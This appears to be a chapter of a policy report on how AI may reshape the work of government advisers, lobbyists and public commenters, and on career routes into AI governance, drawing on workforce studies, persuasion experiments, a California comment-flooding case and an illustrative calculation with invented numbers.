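None of these cases shows whether AI has changed whom governments employ. *AI adoption in bureaucracies* (Pieroni and Rossello Roig, 2026) studies the staff of US federal agencies from early 2019 to late 2024, using quarterly employment records and a published index that scores each occupation by how closely AI's abilities match its tasks. An agency's exposure is the average score of its staff. Because the scores are fixed, exposure changes only when the agency's mix of occupations changes.

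The researchers compared quarterly changes in exposure with changes in the workforce shares of routine staff (administrative, clerical and blue-collar jobs) and expert staff (professional and technical jobs). They controlled for changes in average pay, total headcount, age, education, length of service and type of appointment.

| When exposure rose by one standard deviation (0.0718) in a quarter | Associated change |
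|---|---|
| Routine staff | 1.42 percentage points lower |
| Expert staff | 1.50 percentage points higher |
| Median salary divided by mean salary | 0.011 higher |

In an agency of 1,000 people, this means about 14 fewer routine staff and 15 more experts. The last row means that typical pay moved closer to average pay. The pattern for routine and expert staff held with a different exposure index. The researchers describe it as reallocation rather than displacement, but they controlled for headcount, so the results show how the mix of jobs changed, not whether agencies employed fewer people overall.

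Despite its title, the study does not measure AI adoption, and Pieroni and Rossello Roig say it cannot identify the effects of AI. Suppose an agency closes a vehicle workshop and replaces ten mechanics with ten lawyers. Its exposure to AI rises, because AI's abilities match a lawyer's tasks better than a mechanic's, while its routine share falls and its expert share rises. The agency would fit the pattern even if nobody there had used AI. The researchers also think that some sudden changes, such as the Army's in 2020, probably reflect reorganisations or new job classifications.

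The period is also too early to show much. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about two-thirds of the way through the 23 quarters, and the data end before the first live use of Consult. They also end before the Trump administration's large cuts to the federal workforce in 2025, so extending the study to 2026 would require separating the effect of AI from the effect of those cuts.

A forecast for the same workforce reached a similar result. In an interview with the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2025), Bill Resh of Georgia State University described using GPT-4 to score the knowledge, skills and abilities that federal occupations require, across more than two million positions. Most occupations scored high on how far AI could help with the work or change it, and low on how far AI could replace the worker. Clerical jobs with repetitive, rule-based tasks scored higher on replacement.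 As in the French study of parliamentary assistants, a language model was rating what language models can do. Resh also gives ethical reasons for leaving judgment to humans, so his conclusions are partly about what AI should be allowed to do.

Policy analysts are among the workers Resh expects AI to help more than replace. Sorting consultation responses is repetitive work, but in Britain policy officials often do it. As with Ms Hale's assistant, a score cannot show how many of these officials a department would keep once Consult did the sorting.

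## Advocates: lobbying, public comments and persuasion

Ms Hale's bill drew a memo from a utilities association and four hundred emails from a parents' group. Advocates like these, campaigners, think-tank authors and citizens who answer consultations are all advisers outside government. The thesis therefore predicts AI can take over their writing, and recent experiments suggest it can also do much of the persuading. But officials check who is speaking, which may protect some advocates.

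### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Software randomly assigned each participant a human or an AI persuader, and participants were not told which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, so that the researchers could subtract changes unrelated to persuasion.

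AI moved opinions about 13 points further than the control conversation did. The table shows how the human persuaders compared.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
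| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

None of the 275 online workers and debaters did better than the AI's average, though the debaters included four world champions, chose the topics themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, they also practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

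AI's lead seems to come from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. This limited version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

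The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 7p and AI raised it by 21p.

Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second decision about donating.

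### Persuading a minister

A minister differs from these participants in ways that matter to a lobbyist. The participants were paid to take part and did not know who was writing to them. A minister would not give an anonymous stranger 14 minutes, and she has officials who can check a claim, opponents who will attack it and a party that may already have a position. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience knows and trusts. They also did not test speech or in-person meetings.

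AI would probably keep a smaller lead over human persuaders when the audience knows the subject well. It beat them by 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue, and by 5.4 points among those who knew relatively more. Most ministers know more about their own brief than either group knew about the issue.

Speed also matters less to a lobbyist than it did to the debaters. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters had to compose each reply during the conversation, whereas a lobbyist can spend a week on a memo. But the lobbyist can also have AI write the memo, which may be the better choice if people respond to the number of claims. Labelling the memo as AI-generated might not deter this, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

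How much it matters that persuasion fades depends on when the minister decides. A lobbyist who speaks to her the day before she signs an order only needs the effect to last until the next day. If a bill takes a year to pass, someone has to keep making the case, which favours people who can get repeated meetings.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

AI can also help advocates show that many people agree with them. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails against the rules, while most items attract fewer than ten comments. It rejected the rules 7 to 5.

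According to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026), the emails came through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not tell the newspaper who had paid for the campaign.

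It isn't certain that AI wrote any of the emails. After the story appeared, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said AI had not written the letters in this campaign, though other clients were using the tool for theirs. He refused to explain how the company had produced these letters, citing confidentiality.

The agency's staff became suspicious without using an AI detector. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* that one email thanked the agency's head, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several others came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Staff then contacted 172 of the people named on the emails. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. Clevinger suggested that those three had forgotten.

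The agency decided it could not judge the whole batch from five replies. That was reasonable, because people who discover a letter they never wrote may be more likely to reply than people who remember sending one. In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate.

It is also uncertain whether the emails changed the outcome. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he said so in a sponsored article, where he had reason to boast. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, an earlier version of the newspaper's story, describes other pressures. The local U.S. attorney had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and in 2023 a federal court had struck down a gas ban in Berkeley. Almost 40 local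 governments also opposed the rules. Two members would have had to change sides for the rules to pass, and there is no public evidence that the emails moved two votes.

### Identity and authorship

The agency's staff asked whether the people named in the emails had sent them or had allowed someone to send them, but never tried to find out who wrote them. An email written entirely by a chatbot passes this identity test if the resident sends it, but one that a consultant writes by hand fails if the consultant sends it in a resident's name without asking.

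Public comments can be faked without AI. The Labor Department received more than 12,000 comments in favour of opening retirement accounts to private equity and cryptocurrency, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People*, which relays an investigation by Bloomberg. The comments followed five templates, and some carried the names of people who had died. People could also inflate the comment count on regulations.gov, the site where the US public comments on proposed federal rules, without writing extra comments. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain that anyone attaching a file could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the total. Reporters cited 500,000 comments on one proposal that had received about 164,000. The government removed the question about how many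 people a commenter represented in September 2026.

AI makes such fraud harder to spot. Repeated wording helped expose the forged Labor Department comments, but a language model could write 12,000 different letters. Only checking the names would then reveal the forgery.

California has since written the distinction between identity and authorship into law. Senate Bill 1159 passed without a vote against it, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), an AI system does not count as a "person" with the right to comment, request records or speak at a meeting. The law also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a human took part. But people may use AI for their own comments, as long as they send roughly as many as an ordinary person would. The bill's sponsor, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, told the Los Angeles Times that the point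 was "to say that these laws are about humans".

That is only partly true, because several of the laws it amends also count companies and associations as persons, so a trade association can still send AI-written briefs in its own name. CiviClick supports the law and says it already complies. If Clevinger is right that AI did not write the letters about gas heaters, the new ban would not have covered them even if every name was false, although other fraud laws might have.

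Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed an earlier version of the bill, objecting that it put up barriers to participation without doing much about fraud (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1159*, 2026). The final version met part of this objection by protecting people's own use of AI. It also lets agencies use AI-detection tools, but these will not identify fraud, because honest residents may also use chatbots.

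Checking commenters' identities directly is difficult. New Mexico's environment department learned that about 42 of more than 17,500 comments on a data centre's air permits might be fraudulent. KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026) reports that the department responded with an automatic email asking each commenter who gives an email address to confirm the comment. This will catch a forger who uses the victim's real address, but a forger who enters his own can confirm the comment himself.

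Chris Schmitz, who developed the accountability theory with Joanna Bryson, suggests a stricter rule. He told Stokel-Walker that the obvious way to prevent flooding is to "just get every citizen to say one thing". This limit would stop one person from sending five hundred AI-written objections, but it would not stop a campaign from helping twenty thousand real people send one each. It would not have affected the four campaigns behind most responses to the British water review if each response came from a different person.

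Limiting each person to one comment would also require a reliable identity check. An employee who wants to warn a regulator about her own company might not comment if she has to prove who she is, and a resident who learns something new after commenting could not add it. An agency could reduce both problems by accepting confidential evidence separately and letting people revise their comments.

Rules for professional advocates follow the same division. Lobbyists must register regardless of who or what writes their briefs. A witness whom a congressional committee puts under oath may read out a statement that a chatbot wrote. She commits perjury if she knows that an important part of it is false, but not if she repeats an invented figure in good faith, so the oath does more to keep her honest than to make the text accurate.

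These checks keep a human or a registered organisation as the advocate, but they don't protect the jobs of the advocate's writers. An association that registers one lobbyist could use AI to do the work of the lobbyist's five analysts.

### Whether cheap arguments make advocates less valuable

If anyone can produce a good argument for almost nothing, clients will probably pay less for people to do it. Hackenburg and colleagues think companies and campaigns could replace the professionals they now employ to persuade people by text. In their experiments, AI was more persuasive than canvassers who earned £140 an hour.

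Citizens may need less professional help too. Hannah and Paul George, a couple from Kent, estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours opposing a planning application to turn a nearby building into a mosque. They then designed Objector, a service that scans an application, ranks possible grounds for objection and writes letters and speeches for the planning committee. Neighbours who once needed a planning consultant may now manage without one, although the service could also prompt objections from people who would never have hired one.

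The opposite prediction is that AI will increase the advantage of lobbyists who already have access, because deciders have limited time to read. Suppose Hale's assistant receives twenty memos a week and can read ten, so a stranger's memo has about an even chance of being read. If AI raises the number received to two hundred, that chance falls to about 5%. A lobbyist whose memos the assistant always reads was twice as likely as the stranger to be read, and is now twenty times as likely.

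Congress is already short of time. Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, told a House subcommittee in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year. That is about 600 per member per working day. Committees have roughly 40% fewer staff than in 1980.

Research from before chatbots suggests that clients already paid for access more than for arguments. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator brought in 24% less revenue after the senator left office. Their knowledge of policy had not changed, so the loss reflects the value of the connection. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, found that when politicians moved to committees on other subjects, the lobbyists connected to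 them tended to switch subjects too. They also identified experts whom politicians of both parties listened to, but connections earned a more consistent premium than expertise.

Trust does not explain all of this. In a field experiment by Kalla and Broockman (2016), an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of them campaign donors. It told only some offices, chosen at random, that the members were donors. Senior policymakers in those offices were three to four times more likely to make themselves available. An advocate may therefore keep her access because she raises money, whether or not anyone thinks her advice is sound.

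Forged emails give officials a more respectable reason to prefer people they know. Takemura describes two county commissioners in North Carolina who replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. After that experience, an official may well give less weight to later emails and more to residents she has met.

Strangers can also get a hearing. Noveck argues that they give institutions useful answers when asked a specific question, such as which clause would affect their community and how. Her main example is Peer-to-Patent, which asked the public for evidence that an invention was not new and which she says improved patent decisions. Volume achieved much less in Madrid, where residents submitted more than 28,000 proposals to the city's online platform in seven years and the city enacted one. Noveck is not neutral, since she has spent twenty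 years building the kind of system she recommends, but a specific fact is easier to check than a general opinion, whoever sends it.

The second prediction could fail if offices also use AI to read messages. An office that had AI summarise every message would no longer have to choose whom to read, and a stranger's good point could reach Hale along with the lobbyist's. Offices would then have less reason to favour known names. Good prose would still not become valuable again, because sorting messages by theme, as Consult does, removes most of the eloquence.

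The evidence so far suggests that the two predictions apply to different people. Lobbyists whom members will meet can expect to keep their clients and use AI to write their briefs, while the colleagues who used to write them are exposed. Think-tank authors fall in between, because decision-makers value some reports for the author's name and others only for the contents. Newcomers whom nobody in government knows yet may be in the hardest position. Writing a good paper used to be one way to get noticed, but it will work less well if officials receive dozens of competent papers and open the ones from people they have met.

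## Where safety-focused people can add lasting value in governance

Career advice for people who enter governance to make AI safer already distinguishes deciders from advisers. In *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* (Todd, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists "getting things done in government" among the skills he expects to gain value. His main reason is that "people will want decision makers to be real people", and he also expects government to adopt AI slowly because it faces little competition. He thinks civil service posts providing research briefs, advice and administration might shrink, while senior and political posts might grow.

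Todd's argument leaves out a necessary premise, that deciders will prefer human advisers. He describes the skill as knowing whom to talk to and how to present a policy so that it passes. Advisers do most of that, and a norm that keeps deciders human does not require them to take advice from humans. The evidence on trusted access supports such a preference mainly for advisers they already know. Todd partly allows for this problem, since he recommends the standard entry routes to readers who think they can get beyond entry-level posts and routine analysis.

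Cost can also outweigh a preference for humans. Todd gives the example of wedding music, for which most people would prefer a live musician but settle for a recording because it is cheaper and more convenient. A legislator could likewise settle for automated briefings, but she could not automate her vote.

*A Taxonomy of Jobs Deeply Resistant to TAI Automation* gives a bleaker forecast for people whose job is to tell AI systems what an organisation wants, such as project managers. It estimates that an operation of the same size might need 40% to 80% fewer of them, with few openings for beginners. The post does not mention legislative staff, but an assistant who tells a chatbot what Ms Hale wants in her speech does similar work.

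Todd's more recent advice, from an 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in May 2026, concerns timing. He described three scenarios, in which AI companies automate their own research within a couple of years, they do so in the early 2030s, or progress stalls for decades. He guessed that someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. Young people may therefore do better to plan for the early 2030s, even at the risk of arriving too late.

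### Five routes

The table compares five ways to contribute, with US figures for the number of places.

| Route | What lasts | What erodes | Places | Time to enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming a decider | The vote or signature | Little, while the rules hold | 535 voting seats in Congress, about 7,400 in state legislatures | Often decades |
| Working beside a decider | Trust, and being there when she decides | Research notes, letters, first drafts | Up to 18 permanent staff per House member | Months |
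| Institutional checker | The review, if the institution insists on a human | Routine checking, as models improve | 78 lawyers in the House drafting office | Years of training |
| Analysis outside government | A trusted name, and data nobody else has | Papers that AI could write as well | No fixed number, but strong competition | Months |
| Shaping rules on which acts need a human | The rule, until someone amends it | Its effect, if people comply only on paper | Hardly any dedicated posts | Usually after another route |

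### Winning a seat

Scott Wiener's career shows how long it can take to become a decider. He joined San Francisco's Board of Supervisors in 2011 and California's state senate in 2016, wrote the first major state law on AI safety, and won a seat in the U.S. House in November 2026. But Pho's *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* (2026) notes that he will be a freshman and that it is unclear how much he can do about AI. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reports that he will seek a place on a select committee on AI if Democrats form one, and that he is only "cautiously optimistic" about Congress.

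According to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025), 70% of House members had held elected office at some level before joining the House, and 210 had been state or territorial legislators. The members who first won a House seat in November 2024 were 50 years old on average. State legislatures have more seats than Congress, and those seats are useful in themselves. Wiener wrote his AI law as a state legislator, and so did Manny Rutinel, the architect of Colorado's AI law, who also won a House seat in 2026.

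Campaign money helps but does not guarantee a seat. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, a group that favours stricter AI regulation, spent more than $63 million on the 2026 elections, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. A newcomer's chances are worse than ten in 17, because the group also supported sitting members. Public First spent $15 million on Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, and he lost his primary.

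In 2022, donors from the effective altruism movement funded one of the most expensive primary campaigns in US history for Carrick Flynn, a researcher who had never held elected office. He received about half as many votes as the winner. *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power*, a forum post written after his defeat, argues that influencing officials already in office would achieve more. In *2028 Should Not Be AI Safety's First Foray Into Politics*, Jesse Richardson (2025) instead urges people worried about AI not to wait for the next presidential election to enter politics. The 2026 results fit either view, since the safety-minded candidates who won were mostly experienced politicians helped by outside money.

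### Working beside a decider, and the ladder to office

A staffer can start much sooner than a candidate. Todd said in the podcast that people without an AI background can get into policy roles within a couple of months, though many of these jobs are very competitive. He also said that fellowships last from three months to two years. The 2026 election created vacancies too, because every new member has to hire staff. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats could hold 261 House seats, up from 212 in August 2025.

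Expertise may help a newcomer get one of these jobs. In early 2025, an adviser in 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor* pointed out that few US government staff understood AI and its risks deeply. She expected relationship-building and deciding what matters most to take longer to automate than other skills. A staffer with those skills keeps the part of the job that depends on trust, but can lose the job if the member they work for loses an election or decides to use a chatbot instead.

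Working for a member can also lead to a seat in Congress. The Congressional Research Service counted at least 71 former congressional staffers in the House in January 2025, about one member in six. The share was higher among newcomers. *Former congressional staffers to return as representatives* (Lester, 2024) listed 14, seven from each party, among the 62 people who had won a House seat for the first time. Two years earlier, Roll Call's *Familiar faces of the next Congress* (2022) had counted more than a dozen among about 80 newcomers. Some had started in junior jobs. Nick Langworthy, for example, was a district aide who spent much of his time helping people with their problems.

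Few House staffers become members. If every House office filled its 18 permanent posts, there would be about 7,900 staff. Assuming they stayed for three years on average, about 2,600 would leave each year, while about seven former staffers a year enter the House as members, or roughly one in 380. Most staffers never run, so the odds are better for those who do, but a staff job is a poor choice if its only purpose is to lead to a seat.

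Automation could mean fewer people rise from junior staff jobs to Congress. A House member has a fixed allowance for running her office and cannot keep what she doesn't spend, so she has little reason to cut her total payroll. She might instead replace two junior assistants with one experienced aide who uses AI, the kind of change Todd expects across white-collar work. If offices halved their junior posts and former juniors were still as likely to win seats, about half as many would enter Congress. Other people would win those seats, probably more often from business, law or local office.

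If Congress automated its junior posts in the late 2020s, it might not notice the effect on its own membership until the 2050s. New House members are about 50 on average, so someone who fails to get a first job on Capitol Hill at 25 would otherwise have reached the House about 25 years later. The larger route through state and local office would remain, although state legislators' assistants face the same automation.

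### Checking other people's work

The House drafting office is one of the few places where a lawyer can check legislation for a living without belonging to a party. It has added about four posts a year since 2018, on top of replacing lawyers who left. New drafters need years to learn an area of law. Someone who starts in 2027 may therefore not be fully useful until models are much better at the same checks, and the job will last only as long as House members value human review.

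People with a technical background could instead check compliance with AI rules, such as US export controls on advanced chips. According to 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, the main requirement is a quantitative background, but the ability to explain technical ideas to non-experts often matters more than being at the research frontier. Some government posts, especially in military or intelligence work, are open only to US citizens with a security clearance. That requirement limits competition from other people but not necessarily from AI, since an agency could install a model on its own secure network.

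A regulator has stronger reasons than most employers to keep people in jobs testing AI products. If it used AI to test a company's product, the testing tool might come from that company or from a rival. The tool might also share the product's faults, since developers train many models on similar data. Unlike worries about accuracy, these reasons would persist as models improved. But they justify keeping only enough people to design the tests and question the results, so the regulator could still automate most of the testing.

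### Analysis from outside government

Outside analysis can reach a decision-maker quickly. When Wiener spoke to *MIT Technology Review* after his victory, he cited a report published the day before by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Many readers took the report as evidence that Anthropic's AI was contributing meaningfully to its own improvement, and Wiener called it "very concerning". Few other organisations could have produced such a report, because it depended more on measurements and METR's reputation than on good writing.

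AI could increase the demand for this kind of analysis. Todd compares it with American bank tellers after cash machines arrived. The average branch went from 21 tellers to 13, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Total teller employment kept growing until about 2008, and then online banking reduced it. In May 2026 Todd said METR had told him it had about 30 amazing projects but the staff for only one or two in the next quarter. If AI helped its researchers work faster, METR could run more projects without cutting staff.

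By contrast, a think tank that mainly writes opinion papers can produce more of them, but officials won't have more time to read them. Todd advises people to aim for true expertise only if they can reach the front of a field quickly and stay there, because AI will keep raising the standard. Competition among people is also high. The adviser at 80,000 Hours warned in 2025 that federal employees leaving government might be applying for the same think-tank jobs.

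Analysis can still be a good start to a governance career. Jess Whittlestone, whom Todd discusses in the podcast, studied philosophy at Oxford before moving into evidence-based policy and then AI policy. She became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. By then officials were likely to read a paper because she had written it. A young analyst today would need to build a similar reputation before AI can write papers as good as hers.

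### Deciding which acts need a human

Each of the other routes depends partly on rules that nobody has written yet. Wiener supports testing and auditing requirements for AI companies, according to Newsroom America. Whoever drafts such a bill can leave open who does the audit, or require a named human auditor with access to the system and the power to refuse approval. That requirement would turn an exposed role into a protected one and could remain in force long after its drafter had left. Legislatures are making similar choices about their own work, as Chile's deputies did with their labels for AI-written documents.

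A rule of this kind is hard to pass and hard to repeal. NDTV Profit notes that a determined opponent can stop or weaken a federal law more easily than its supporters can pass it, because a bill must pass the House and the Senate and avoid a veto. Repeal faces the same obstacles. State rules are less secure because Congress can override them. Wiener opposes broad federal pre-emption, which would override state AI laws.

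Hardly anyone writes these rules full-time. Most of the people who do the work are members, staffers and drafting lawyers, along with a few outside experts, so a newcomer usually needs to start in another job. Some of those experts have an interest in the outcome. Todd notes that professions such as medicine and law can lobby for standards that protect their members' jobs. A proposal from policy analysts that only humans may write policy analysis would deserve the same suspicion. A requirement that someone be able to explain and reverse a decision is easier to defend, because it protects the person affected.

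### An example with invented numbers

Automation might affect the choice between analysis and running for office, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. If an analyst produces 1 unit of useful influence a year for three years, and AI then halves her contribution to 0.5 a year for the next seven, her total over ten years is 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 units, compared with 10 without automation.

Her colleague runs for office. For three years she spends most of her time raising money and meeting voters, so she produces only 0.3 a year, or 0.9 in total. If she wins, the seat is worth 20 a year for seven years, or 140. The break-even chance of winning is the one at which her expected total equals the analyst's.

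| | AI halves analysis from year 4 | No automation |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's total over ten years | 6.5 | 10 |
| Candidate's total before the result | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Extra from seven years in the seat | 140 | 140 |
| Extra from seven years of analysis after losing | 3.5 | 7 |
| Break-even chance if a loser produces nothing more | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Break-even chance if a loser returns to analysis | 1.54% | 1.58% |

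If a defeated candidate produces nothing more, the break-even chance of winning is the analyst's total minus 0.9, divided by 140. That is 5.6 ÷ 140 = 4% with automation and 9.1 ÷ 140 = 6.5% without it. Automation makes running more attractive because it reduces what she gives up.

If a defeated candidate can return to analysis, automation barely changes the chance of winning she needs to break even. From year 4 she does the same work as an analyst who never ran, so AI reduces both of their totals equally. Running means giving up 2.1 units in the first three years, before automation starts. Winning adds 140 units, minus the 3.5 she would have produced as an analyst from year 4. She therefore breaks even at a 1.54% chance of winning (2.1 ÷ 136.5), compared with 1.58% (2.1 ÷ 133) without automation.

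For someone who can go back to her old job, the automation of analysis is therefore a weak reason to run. It could even be a reason not to run. If AI removes so many analysts' jobs that a defeated candidate cannot get one, the chance of winning she needs to break even rises from 1.58% without automation to 4%. A person who keeps a licence to practise law or a good relationship with a former employer can reasonably run with a lower chance of winning.

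### What a seat is worth, and when

The results depend heavily on the assumption that a seat is worth 20 times an analyst's early work. That figure is within the range Todd guessed for someone with ten years in government, but he was not talking specifically about legislators. A seat is worth only the difference between what its holder does and what the other likely winner would have done, and voters and parties limit that difference.

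In 2026 voters were pushing many candidates in the same direction. Two-thirds of voters in an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit thought AI would do society more harm than good. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat heavily backed by a rival group that wants light regulation, also called for federal guardrails. If most members will vote for an AI bill anyway, a safety-focused member contributes mainly by improving its text and winning over colleagues. She also has only one vote, and a spokesman for the rival group pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 in the Senate. Hashim expected the Democrats to have at most 56.

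If the seat were worth 2 units a year instead of 20, the candidate who can return to analysis would need a 20% chance of winning with automation and 30% without it. Automation makes a real difference in this case because the analysis she gives up by winning is a larger share of the seat's value. At either level, most newcomers should probably look for another route until they have a record that voters know.

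Early influence may also matter more than later influence. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation is much more likely after the 2026 election, and Wiener fears that time is running out. People already working as staffers, drafters and analysts will shape any bill Congress takes up in 2027. If every unit of influence in the first three years counts three times, the analyst's total with automation is 12.5, and the candidate who can return to analysis needs a 4.6% chance of winning instead of 1.54%. Under Todd's shortest scenario, the seat might come too late to matter.

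This objection is weaker for someone still at university. As Todd points out, a student who graduates in 2029 may have little influence in the shortest scenario whatever she chooses. She gives up little by preparing for a later one, and a staff job would let her contribute early while she learned how a legislature works. An experienced analyst whom members already consult has more to lose by leaving to campaign, and could reasonably stay where she is.

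A member who approves whatever an AI system recommends adds little. Suppose she adds only 0.2 units a year. Seven years in office would then produce 1.4, less than the 3.5 she would have produced as an analyst after automation, so the campaign would not be justified even if she were certain to win. Her influence would pass to the people who ran the system, as a minister's could with Diella. A safety-focused member could guard against this by paying one assistant to argue against each AI-written briefing before she votes, though her successor could abolish the post.
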